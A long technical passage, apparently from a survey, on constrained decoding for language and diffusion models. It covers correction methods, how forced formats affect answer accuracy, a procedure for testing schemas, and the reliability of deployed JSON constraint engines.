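The mask keeps the particles valid. In *LatticeBridge*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) left it out and instead gave higher weights to particles that came closer to containing all the required phrases. With a small model and 96 particles, all the phrases appeared in 75.8%, 47.3% and 2.3% of outputs on three datasets. This was better than the other decoding methods they tried, but the method doesn't guarantee that an output will contain every phrase.

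### Using a simpler model to look ahead

The correction factor is hard to compute because a language model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far. A hidden Markov model instead moves randomly between a finite number of hidden states, and its next-token probabilities depend only on the current state. A backward pass over all pairs of hidden state and automaton state can therefore calculate the exact probability that it will finish with a valid output.

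Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, then use the hidden Markov model's forecast to adjust the language model's probabilities. For the function-calling tests, generating two million training samples took about two hours on one graphics processor, and training the hidden Markov model took between 0.2 and 3 hours. With 1,024 hidden states, the method took 3.1 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, and with 16,384 it took 10.2 times as long, whereas a mask alone adds little time.

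They used these adjusted probabilities in sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects some of the simpler model's errors. On JSON function calls with 16 particles, accuracy was 69.7% with local masking, 71.5% with the smaller hidden Markov model and 71.6% with the larger one, so the extra hidden states added little at that number of particles. The next table shows the share of 500 database questions for which the generated SQL query returned the right result.

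| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With eight particles, the hidden Markov model was only 0.1 points better than the budget mask, which takes much less compute. With one particle, it was worse than either mask because nothing corrected its mistakes. These figures are based on correct answers rather than distance from the conditional distribution, so they are only indirect evidence of how much bias each method removes.

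The factor is harder to compute for nested formats. Maene and Van den Broeck explain in *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars* that computing it is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even with a hidden Markov model. It is feasible for grammars that allow only one way to parse each text, but generating an output then takes time proportional to the cube of its length.

The method instead estimates the probability that the next k tokens will stay legal. This estimate is never below the hidden Markov model's exact factor, and it approaches that factor as k increases. With k = 0, the method is the same as local masking. In the city example, k = 1 would be enough because the problem appears at the next token.

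The method applies to LL(1) grammars, where one symbol is enough to choose each rule, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the output. Maene and Van den Broeck tested it on a text notation for molecules, using a small Gemma 4 model. They counted an output as valid only if chemistry software accepted the molecule, a stricter test than the grammar. With k = 4, the small model matched the validity and diversity of a model about twice as large and ran 8.3% faster.

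Nie and colleagues also tried a way to look one step ahead that takes even less computation because it doesn't run any model again. It uses the probabilities at the current position in place of those at the next. In one bracket test, this reduced the total variation distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, while an exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the method made the bias worse. The city example suggests a reason, since the probability of "Delhi" as the first token is a poor guide to its probability after "New".

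If the estimated factor is off by at most δ for every token, and its true average under local masking is m, then the total variation distance at that step is at most δ/(m − δ). At the first step of the city example, m is 0.366, so an error of 0.05 can cause a distance of at most 0.16. If m were 0.001, the error would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to be less than 1, the largest possible distance.

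### Corrections from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues train a small separate model to predict whether the output will be valid. Its inputs are the parser's state, the progress through the current word or symbol, and the candidate token. A constraint engine already tracks the first two. For each grammar, they train the model on data from 1,000 sequences that the language model generated, each labelled as valid or invalid. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the small model's prediction for that token.

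The experiments measured the result by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. With Mistral 7B, a small neural network was closer to the conditional distribution than ordinary masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, and a simpler logistic regression was closer on 12. The regression took 2.5 seconds per sample, less than masking alone, because its outputs were often shorter. Both versions also improved on masking for three of four SQL queries.

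However, the parser's state contains little information about what the text means. The state would be the same for customers in New York and India, so a correction trained on many messages would have to settle on a value between 0.01 and 0.95. The tests used a separately trained correction for each grammar, and such a correction may work less well on a service whose prompts vary widely.

Another approach changes the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and updates the model according to the quality of its complete outputs. A penalty discourages large changes to the model's original probabilities. The training aims to improve outputs under the mask rather than to reproduce the original model's conditional distribution.

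### Which methods keep the format guarantee

The table applies when the mask is correct and the token limit is large enough for at least one valid output. Masked steps in the table use a budget mask.

| Method | Always returns a valid output? | Are the probabilities right? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget mask alone | Yes | No, and more computation doesn't help |
| Scoring every valid output | Yes | Yes, but only practical for small finite formats |
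| Rejection sampling | No, it may return nothing, but never an invalid output | Yes |
| Grammar-aligned decoding with masked steps | Yes | Only in the limit of many samples |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with masked steps | Yes | Only in the limit of many particles |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rewards only | No | No, because the rewards also change the target |
| Hidden Markov model with one particle | Yes | Approximately |
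| Parser-based correction with masked steps | Yes | Approximately |

The format guarantee holds even if the correction factor is inaccurate, as long as the software applies the factor only to tokens that the mask allows and never gives all of them probability zero.

### Why diffusion models need a different method

Diffusion language models start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, the network predicts a separate distribution for every blank position. The software draws a token for each, keeps some and blanks the rest again.

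A left-to-right mask fails for diffusion language models because the text before a position may be incomplete, so the automaton's state can't be determined, and because tokens drawn at the same time can conflict. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate the conflict with a two-character number that can be "1." or ".1". Separate masks would allow a point in each position, so two independent draws could produce "..", which is invalid.

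Forcing the model to work from left to right solves the technical problem but can make the output worse. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on C++ programming tasks with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, only 66.3% of the programs were syntactically valid, compared with 74.2% without any constraint. In one case, the forced order made another model repeat the same if statement until it ran out of space.

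### Exact inference within one step

Within a single step, the draws are independent, and this makes the correction factor easy to compute. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability of token t at position i, and let bᵢ(q) be the total probability of a valid ending if the automaton is in state q after position i. At the last position, b is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. The software then works backwards:

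bᵢ₋₁(q) = Σₜ pᵢ(t) bᵢ(next(q, t)),

where next(q, t) is the state that token t leads to. If a token has no legal next state, its term is 0. To draw a sample, the software goes from left to right and chooses each token with probability proportional to pᵢ(t) bᵢ(next(q, t)).

Suppose the format requires exactly one digit and one point, in either order, and the digit is always 1.

| Position | Digit | Point |
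|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The valid outputs "1." and ".1" have probabilities 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Without a constraint, 46% of draws would be invalid. The backward pass gives a factor of 0.6 after a digit and 0.4 after a point. The software therefore chooses a digit first with probability 0.42/0.54, or 78%, and must then choose a point. Masking from left to right would choose a digit first 70% of the time.

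The final output is always valid because each step draws a complete valid text of the right length, and the rest of that text is always a valid way to complete the tokens the software keeps. A diffusion model has a fixed number of positions, unlike a language model's ordinary token loop, so the calculation already includes the token limit.

The probabilities are exact only within each step. After the software keeps some tokens, the network makes new predictions for the blank positions, which the earlier calculation couldn't take into account. This is the same problem as in the city example, but between steps instead of tokens, so it wouldn't arise with only one step. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) tests for this bias by comparing constrained samples with rejection sampling on six models, and corrects it with a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

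### What constraints recover in diffusion models

Dang and Ermon tested their method on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. These are the results for JSON output on the part of the test that comes from real users.

| Model and decoding | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
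| Dream-7B, greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Dream-7B, random sampling | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, greedy | 89.5% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, random sampling | 84.7% | 56.6% | 63.3% |

Dream's accuracy fell from 63.9% with greedy decoding to 22.3% with random sampling. Broken formats caused almost all of the drop. Among Dream's valid outputs, about 74% were correct with greedy decoding and 71% with sampling. The constraint raised accuracy with sampling to 69.0%. LLaDA's accuracy fell only three points with sampling, so a drop as large as Dream's isn't a general property of diffusion models.

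Part of the benefit comes from choosing which tokens to keep. Diffusion software usually keeps the tokens with the most confident predictions first. Dang and Ermon calculate this confidence under the constraint, so a token that fits badly with the rest of the format counts as less certain. In a Python-like format, Dream's greedy accuracy was 22.4% without a constraint, 61.5% with the constraint alone, and 69.7% when the constrained confidence was also used to choose which tokens to keep.

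The direct calculation goes through the positions one by one and more than doubled the time per output. A faster version first draws the automaton's state at the middle position. It can then process the two halves in parallel, divide each half again, and so on. It added only 4% to the time.

### Nested formats and field order

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) lets the model propose one token at a time and rejects it if no valid text could contain it along with the tokens fixed so far. This is the earlier method that ignores the length of gaps, and Zhang and colleagues found that it gets stuck in practice. In one C++ program, a single blank remained where the code needed several more tokens.

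Zhang and colleagues' own method fills the earlier gaps with up to ten random combinations of tokens and accepts a proposal if at least one combination can lead to a valid text. Although this method can still run out of space, 99.0% to 99.7% of single JSON outputs from four models were valid, compared with 92.1% to 94.9% for the earlier method.

Both methods check only whether a valid completion exists. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *DConstrain* that this check determines which outputs are possible but not how probable they should be. Their method does the exact probability calculation at each step for JSON schemas, including nested ones.

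It also removes a restriction in earlier exact methods, which kept the automaton small by requiring an object's fields to appear in a fixed order. Cao and colleagues instead separately record which fields are complete while the model runs, using one bit per field, so the compiled rules can stay the same whatever the model has already written.

They tested both versions on 2,495 function-calling tasks.

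| Model | Correct, fixed order | Correct, any order | Valid in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.2 | 72.71% | 81.60% | 100% |
| DiffusionGemma | 37.27% | 81.56% | 100% |

Without a constraint, accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between the two order settings, so the prompts do not explain the improvement. The fixed order had excluded valid outputs that the models gave high probability. Even exact inference can't recover these outputs, because it gives the right probabilities only for the rule the developer compiled.

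## What a forced format does to the accuracy of the answer

A constrained code changes how data is written without losing any of it, because the decoder can recover the original. A mask can't be undone in this way. If it forbids the token the model would have chosen, the software draws a different one, which may not mean the same thing, and the output doesn't show that the token was replaced.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was writing a TypeScript function to count even and odd palindromes. Without a constraint, the model called a helper function, isPalindrome, and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint engine didn't support calls to functions defined later, so it blocked the rest of the name after "is". The model instead wrote isNaN, a built-in function that tests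 whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had no syntax or type errors, but it gave the wrong results.

### When the right answer is missing from the format

Suppose a program extracts company details from news articles, and its schema requires an integer in the field "employees". One article doesn't include the number of employees. The table shows possible probabilities for the model's next token after the field name, treating each number as a single token.

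| Next token | No mask | Integer required | Integer or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 80% | 0% | 90.9% |
| quotation mark (to write "not stated") | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 5% | 62.5% | 5.7% |
| 120 | 3% | 37.5% | 3.4% |

If the schema requires an integer for a company's number of employees and the source text doesn't give one, the program still stores a number the model invented, and a validator accepts it. Retrying with the same mask produces another number. The model might write 0, but then the program can't distinguish a missing figure from a company without employees. If the schema also allows null, JSON's standard way to show that there is no value, the model can give the right answer.

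Sometimes the input doesn't fit the schema at all. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a user who sends a photo of an elephant to a program that reads receipts, and argues that the model should be free to reply in ordinary text. A schema can also handle this case by allowing either a receipt or an object with an error message. The choice between them has to come first, because if the error field is at the end, the model has already had to invent a shop and a total.

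Nguyen, Silva and colleagues apply the rescaling rule of local masking to the correct answer in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026). If the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are fixed, the mask can't lower the correct answer's probability when the format allows that answer, but reduces it to 0 when the format doesn't. In the example, the probability of null rises from 80% to 90.9% if the format allows null and falls to 0% if it doesn't.

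The result has two limits. A right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, which matters when comparing studies. The result also doesn't cover wrong answers, which can become much more common. In the earlier city example, most of the outputs a validator would have rejected became New Delhi, a valid wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested masks that forbid the requested labels. Four small Qwen models had to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only words such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, in one case from 92.6% to 83.4%. The models usually found an allowed word with the right meaning, but a model restricted to an integer field cannot write a synonym for "unknown".

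### The dispute over reasoning in 2024 and 2025

The early experiments used models that are now old, but they shaped the later debate. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with several ways of getting a structured answer. They used three reasoning tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems
- Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names
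- Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks a series of swaps

"Let Me Speak Freely?" varied the wording of the prompts and used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. It concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy happened without a mask. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt described a JSON schema. Almost all of its JSON parsed, so syntax errors don't explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON outputs on this task had parsing errors.

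For GPT-4o mini, the study also included OpenAI's newer schema mode, which does use constrained decoding.

| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | Older JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On all three tasks, enforcing the schema gave better results than only requesting a format, although the difference on Shuffled Objects was tiny. These figures already suggested that the mask wasn't the main problem.

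In *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for dottxt, a company that develops structured generation software, Kurt found that the prompts for free text and JSON differed greatly. One JSON prompt for Last Letter included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. Measured accuracy also depended on how answers were extracted. For the same recorded outputs of Llama 3 8B, it was 35% when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57% when the second model did, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

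Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with better prompts.

| Task | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

The improvements are small. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so a gain of four percentage points amounts to six answers. The rerun is good evidence that masks don't cause a large loss of accuracy in this model, but weak evidence that they improve reasoning. Castillo's independent test of Google's Gemini, reported in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, did find a loss. On Shuffled Objects, Gemini scored 97.2% in free text and 86.2% with an enforced schema.

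*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why some formats must reduce what a model can solve. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential calculations before it writes a token. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model must reach its answer within that limit. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it can then solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is widely believed to be outside this class.

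The limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps before its answer. For any computation, there is a model of fixed depth that can carry it out by writing one token per step. The proof of the limit covers only formats with finitely many possible outputs, so it doesn't apply to a schema with a reasoning field of unlimited length. Even without a mask, the same limit would apply to a model that obeyed a prompt to answer with one word.

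The CRANE method lets the model reason freely and turns on the mask only between the markers << and >>. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems that use variables instead of numbers.

| Model | Short answer, no mask | Mask throughout | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
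| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The mask didn't make any of these models less accurate than they were with short answers alone. Most of them lost accuracy because they had no room to write out their reasoning. But CRANE gave up the format guarantee, because it relies on the prompt alone to get the model to put its answer between the markers. Across the nine models tested, between 88% and 100% of its expressions were valid.

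### Separating the prompt from the mask

In 2026, *The Format Tax* measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. Six open models answered the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. Average accuracy was 61.5%, 57.3% and 55.7%, so asking for the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant loss, and in 36 of these the loss was already present without the mask.

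One reason a forced format can lower accuracy is that models write less when they have to use one. About 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, and the pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

The mask had larger effects in some cases than the averages suggest. On competition mathematics in JSON, it added to the accuracy loss for four of the six models. SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points from the prompt alone and 22.8 points with the mask. In XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on these problems was close to the free-text level without a mask but fell by 59 points with one. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. This did not happen in JSON, perhaps because the model's training for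 structured output concentrated on that format.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the October study. They tested eleven open models with the same prompt and required format, with and without a mask. These are some of their GSM8K results with JSON as the required format. The mask also required the answer to be a non-negative integer.

| Model | Valid without a mask | Correct without a mask | Correct with a mask |
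|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they score answers differently. The October study counts an answer as correct only if the output is valid, and it treats JSON inside code markers as a failure. *The Format Tax* also counts right answers found in outputs that don't parse. The first score measures how useful the output is to a program with a strict parser, while the second shows whether the format changed the model's reasoning. A mask can therefore raise the first score and lower the second.

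Rules about the content of the answer can also help. On Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues required the answer to have exactly four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON, it scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the format. Adding the four-letter rule raised the score to 71.0%. Some of the improvement came from removing spaces in answers such as "h e n e", which a better parser could also do. In other cases, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and with the rule it gave the complete answer.

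### Reasoning before the format starts

The simplest solution is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model first writes a draft without a mask, then writes the structured output in a second, masked run with the draft in its context.

In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object containing only the answer. With ordinary masking it returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a draft first, it returned the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, drafting first raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Across six models and four datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

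The paper attributes the improvement to the probability the model gives to allowed tokens. Without a draft, the model would often start with a word such as "Ok", so the opening brace is unlikely, and forcing it puts the model in a context it would rarely have produced itself. After a draft, JSON is a likely continuation. But the draft also lets the model work out the answer first, so comparing the method with ordinary masking doesn't separate the two effects. CRANE's results suggest that working out the answer first is important on its own.

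*The Format Tax* tested a similar procedure, in which the prompt for the first run didn't mention the format and a second run converted the answer. This procedure significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and made it worse in 2. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before its visible output helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. On writing tasks, where the models had to produce LaTeX documents, the second run recovered part of the lost quality, while the scratchpad didn't close the gap and sometimes made it larger.

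A second run takes more time and tokens. In-Writing, the method from *Thinking Before Constraining*, needs only one run. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask then applies to everything that follows. An opening brace is a risky trigger because the model may use one mid-reasoning, so Nguyen and colleagues use the end-of-text token. When the model produces it, the software starts the JSON object instead of ending the output. With Llama 3 8B, this method scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 74.7% when a larger model converted the free text.

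On the Last Letter task, the October study compared this method with a JSON object that has a reasoning field before the answer field. Both versions used a mask.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

In-Writing guarantees the format of only the final part of the output, so the receiving program has to separate it from the reasoning. The reasoning also needs its own token limit, or it may leave no room for the answer. The October study set this limit at 600 tokens for most tasks.

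### When the rule excludes correct programs

Biagiola and colleagues explain the effect of a constraint by comparing the programs the model is likely to write, those the programming language accepts, and those the constraint engine permits. The constraint helps when it removes programs the language would reject, but does harm when it removes correct programs the model would have written.

The tested engine checks TypeScript's types during generation but doesn't support some features, including imports and functions used before they are defined. The table shows how often programs generated at a temperature of 0.1 passed all their tests.

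| Model | With the mask | Without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |

Without a mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the engine would have rejected 982 of them. Some masked runs also repeated the same text until they reached the time or token limit. With Qwen2.5, this happened in 3.5% of cases, too few to explain the whole 10-point loss.

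Training Qwen2.5 to avoid the unsupported features raised its score with the mask by 5.3 points, but it still scored lower than without a mask. The researchers also tested TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could build a complete rule. This rule improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model. When they removed features from the rule, correctness fell by as much as 97% relative to the complete version.

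A well-matched rule can improve accuracy, as Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) show for requests to web services in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. They automatically turned the services' published specifications into regular expressions, and the mask built from these eliminated addresses, methods and arguments that the specifications don't allow. It also raised the share of correct requests by an average of 209% in one version of the test and 143% in the other, in relative terms. These gains don't contradict the TypeScript results, because the mask removed requests that broke the service's own rules.

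### What determines whether a format does harm

According to all the studies, a model needs to reason before it gives an answer, so the order of the fields matters. In the 2024 experiments, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning on the Last Letter task, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. An engine that writes fields in the schema's order prevents this problem if the schema puts the reasoning first, but causes it every time if the schema puts the answer first.

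The effect of model size is less clear. Small models gain the most from a mask when they often break the format, but some of them can hardly reason inside JSON. Yet in the TypeScript tests, a 32B model lost the most accuracy. A more capable model writes more correct programs, so it can lose more when the rule excludes some of them. Training also matters. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed little or no average loss, while an open 32B model lost several points. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

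The prompt can matter more than any of this. With a mask and a reasoning field, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on Last Letter in Kurt's test and 2% in the October study. Kurt's prompt included a worked example in the required JSON format, and the October prompt had none. The tests differ in other ways, but the example is the most likely reason for the gap. In *The Format Tax*, however, adding examples and descriptions of the format left most of the accuracy loss in place.

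### How to test a format

Results from other models and schemas can't show how a particular format will behave, but a developer can measure it directly.

1. **Collect test cases with known answers.** They should resemble real requests and include some where the information is missing or the input is of the wrong kind.
2. **Run the correct answers through the compiled rule.** If the rule rejects one, the mask makes that answer impossible, and the developer should correct the schema before testing any model.
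3. **Run every case in three ways.** The first run uses free text, the second asks for the format without a mask, and the third uses the same prompt as the second with the mask on. The model, temperature and token limit should stay the same. The difference between the first two runs shows the effect of the prompt, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the mask.
4. **Score correctness and validity separately.** The same parser should extract the answers from all three runs, and it should tolerate code markers, extra spaces and similar variations. The developer can then report how many outputs are valid, how many contain the right answer, and how many do both. *The Format Tax* had to replace its automatic answer matching for mathematics because it missed correct answers in some formats and made the loss look too large.
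5. **Compare the results case by case.** Suppose that in 500 cases, the mask turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 3.6 percentage points. If the mask had no real effect, the 42 changes would split like coin tosses, and a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. Random sampling also changes some answers between runs, so the developer should use greedy decoding or repeat each run several times.
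6. **Log the probability that the mask removes at each step.** This is 1 − α, where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. The log should also record the model's most probable token and the current field.

The last step helps to explain a loss of accuracy. If the mask removes a lot of probability at the opening brace, the model was probably going to write ordinary text, and a clearer prompt or a draft may help. If it removes a lot inside a value, the schema may exclude the answer the model would otherwise have given. In the employees example, the mask removes 92% of the probability when the schema requires an integer, but only 12% when it also allows null. With the integer-only schema, the log would list null as the most probable token, so the developer could see that the schema should allow it.

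A high value is only a warning, because the removed tokens may have been wrong or meant the same as the allowed ones. A low value doesn't show that the answer is right either, because if the schema puts the answer before the reasoning, the model may give nearly all its probability to allowed tokens and still guess. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so their users can only compare the three runs.

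## Checking the guarantee in a deployed system and judging its security value

The proofs for masked decoding assume that every token is chosen under the correct mask and that the caller receives exactly the text those tokens spell. In a product, both conditions depend on several pieces of software, and a fault in any of them can let invalid output through even though the proofs are correct.

### What the proof relies on

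| Part | What it must do | How a fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Schema compiler | Build a rule that accepts nothing the schema forbids | Output that parses as JSON but breaks the schema, usually in the same field each time |
| Tokenizer data | List the exact text of every token in the model's version | Stray or missing characters in many formats at once, often after a model update |
| Mask | Remove every token that can't lead to a valid ending | Rare invalid outputs that depend on how the text splits into tokens |
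| Sampler | Choose only from the tokens the mask allows | Errors or invalid output at particular sampling settings |
| Speculative decoding | Move the automaton back when the large model rejects a drafted token | Invalid output that disappears when the developer turns drafting off |
| Stop handling | Report every ending outside an accepting state | Incomplete output that the software marks as finished |
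| Later editing | Leave the format intact | Output that is valid in the engine's log but invalid when the caller receives it |

The table omits the model's weights because the proof holds for any weights. However, a numerical fault can make the network's scores undefined, and adding minus infinity to an undefined score leaves it undefined. The sampler therefore needs to check for undefined scores and stop if it finds any.

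Speculative decoding can break the bracket format if the automaton doesn't go back when the large model rejects a drafted token. Suppose the text is `[` and the small model drafts `7` and then `7]`, which moves the automaton to q3, the accepting state. The large model accepts `7` but rejects `7]`, so the automaton should go back to q2. If it stays in q3, the mask allows only the end-of-text token, and the output is `[7`, with no closing bracket.

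An engine can draft tokens in parallel without weakening the guarantee. Asadulaev's engine drafts the fields of a JSON object in parallel, then has the model check the whole draft in one run. The engine corrects the first wrong token in a field and continues from there. He proves that the output matches ordinary greedy decoding token for token.

Stop strings are another risk. Many services let the caller specify a string that ends generation wherever it appears. If that string is a line break and the format permits line breaks between fields, the output can end after the first field.

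Editing the finished text can be just as harmful. A privacy filter that replaces a phone number with the word REDACTED produces invalid JSON if the number was not in quotation marks. The filter should instead parse the output, change the value, and then write the JSON again.

In 2026, users of OpenAI's service reported JSON outputs that appeared twice in a row and text values that ended with unrelated characters from foreign scripts. The doubled output is invalid, but the stray characters can pass a schema check because most text fields allow any character. An engineer can't find the faulty part from such reports alone and needs a log of the token numbers, the automaton's states and the text at each later stage.

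### Rules an engine refuses and rules it ignores

When a constraint engine doesn't support part of a schema, it can reject the schema or accept it and ignore the unsupported part. Rejection is inconvenient, but the developer knows about it. If the engine ignores a rule, whether the output obeys that rule depends on the model, just as it would without a mask. dottxt's *Supported JSON Schema Features* describes the safer policy, in which a request with an unsupported keyword or combination of keywords fails with an error message that identifies the problem.

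Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, for *JSONSchemaBench* and tested six constraint systems on most of them. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and how many of those it produced a valid output for. The open-source engines ran with the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI's service used its own model.

| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
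|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI accepted few of the hard schemas, but its outputs matched all the ones it accepted. On two easier collections, its outputs failed to match a few of the schemas it accepted. The open-source engines accepted more schemas than they produced valid output for, and this gap has more than one cause. Each schema had a limit of 40 seconds for compilation and 40 seconds for generation, and a timeout counted as a failure. Timeouts explain most of the gap for Outlines.

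A second test separates the causes better. The official JSON Schema Test Suite has 45 categories of small schemas, with examples of valid and invalid data for each schema. To pass a case, an engine had to permit every valid example and block every invalid one. The table counts the categories in which each type of failure occurred at least once.

| Engine | Schema rejected or failed to compile | Valid data blocked | Invalid data permitted |
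|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar almost never rejected a schema, but it permitted invalid data in 38 of the 45 categories. A developer who judged engines by how many schemas they accept would have preferred XGrammar to Guidance, although Guidance enforced the rules much better. The difference can be hard to see with a good model, which may follow rules that the mask doesn't enforce.

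These figures are from January 2025, and the engines have changed since, so they are a poor guide to which one is best now. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, a later study, tested five models on its own schemas. Between 78.6% and 92.9% of outputs matched the schema without a mask, and all of them did with either XGrammar or Outlines. That result doesn't show that the engines now enforce every JSON Schema keyword. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models without masks, notes that commercial structured-output features differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema, so a test result should include the exact version.

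### When providers reject a realistic schema

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 35 PDF documents with five schemas. The largest schema, for company financial reports, had 369 fields. When the schema was given only in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs were valid. The number fell to 77 with the providers' structured-output modes.

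Nearly all of this drop came from the résumé schema. In the first experiment, 26 of its 42 outputs were valid. In the second, none were, because all three providers rejected the schema. The other four schemas together lost only four valid outputs. No model produced valid output for the financial reports in either experiment.

The small net change combines large effects in opposite directions. On research papers, GPT-5.2 filled in 6.2% of fields correctly from the prompt alone and 51.0% in structured mode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 49.0% to zero on the same papers, because in structured mode the two Claude models succeeded only with the sports schema. On credit agreements, GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

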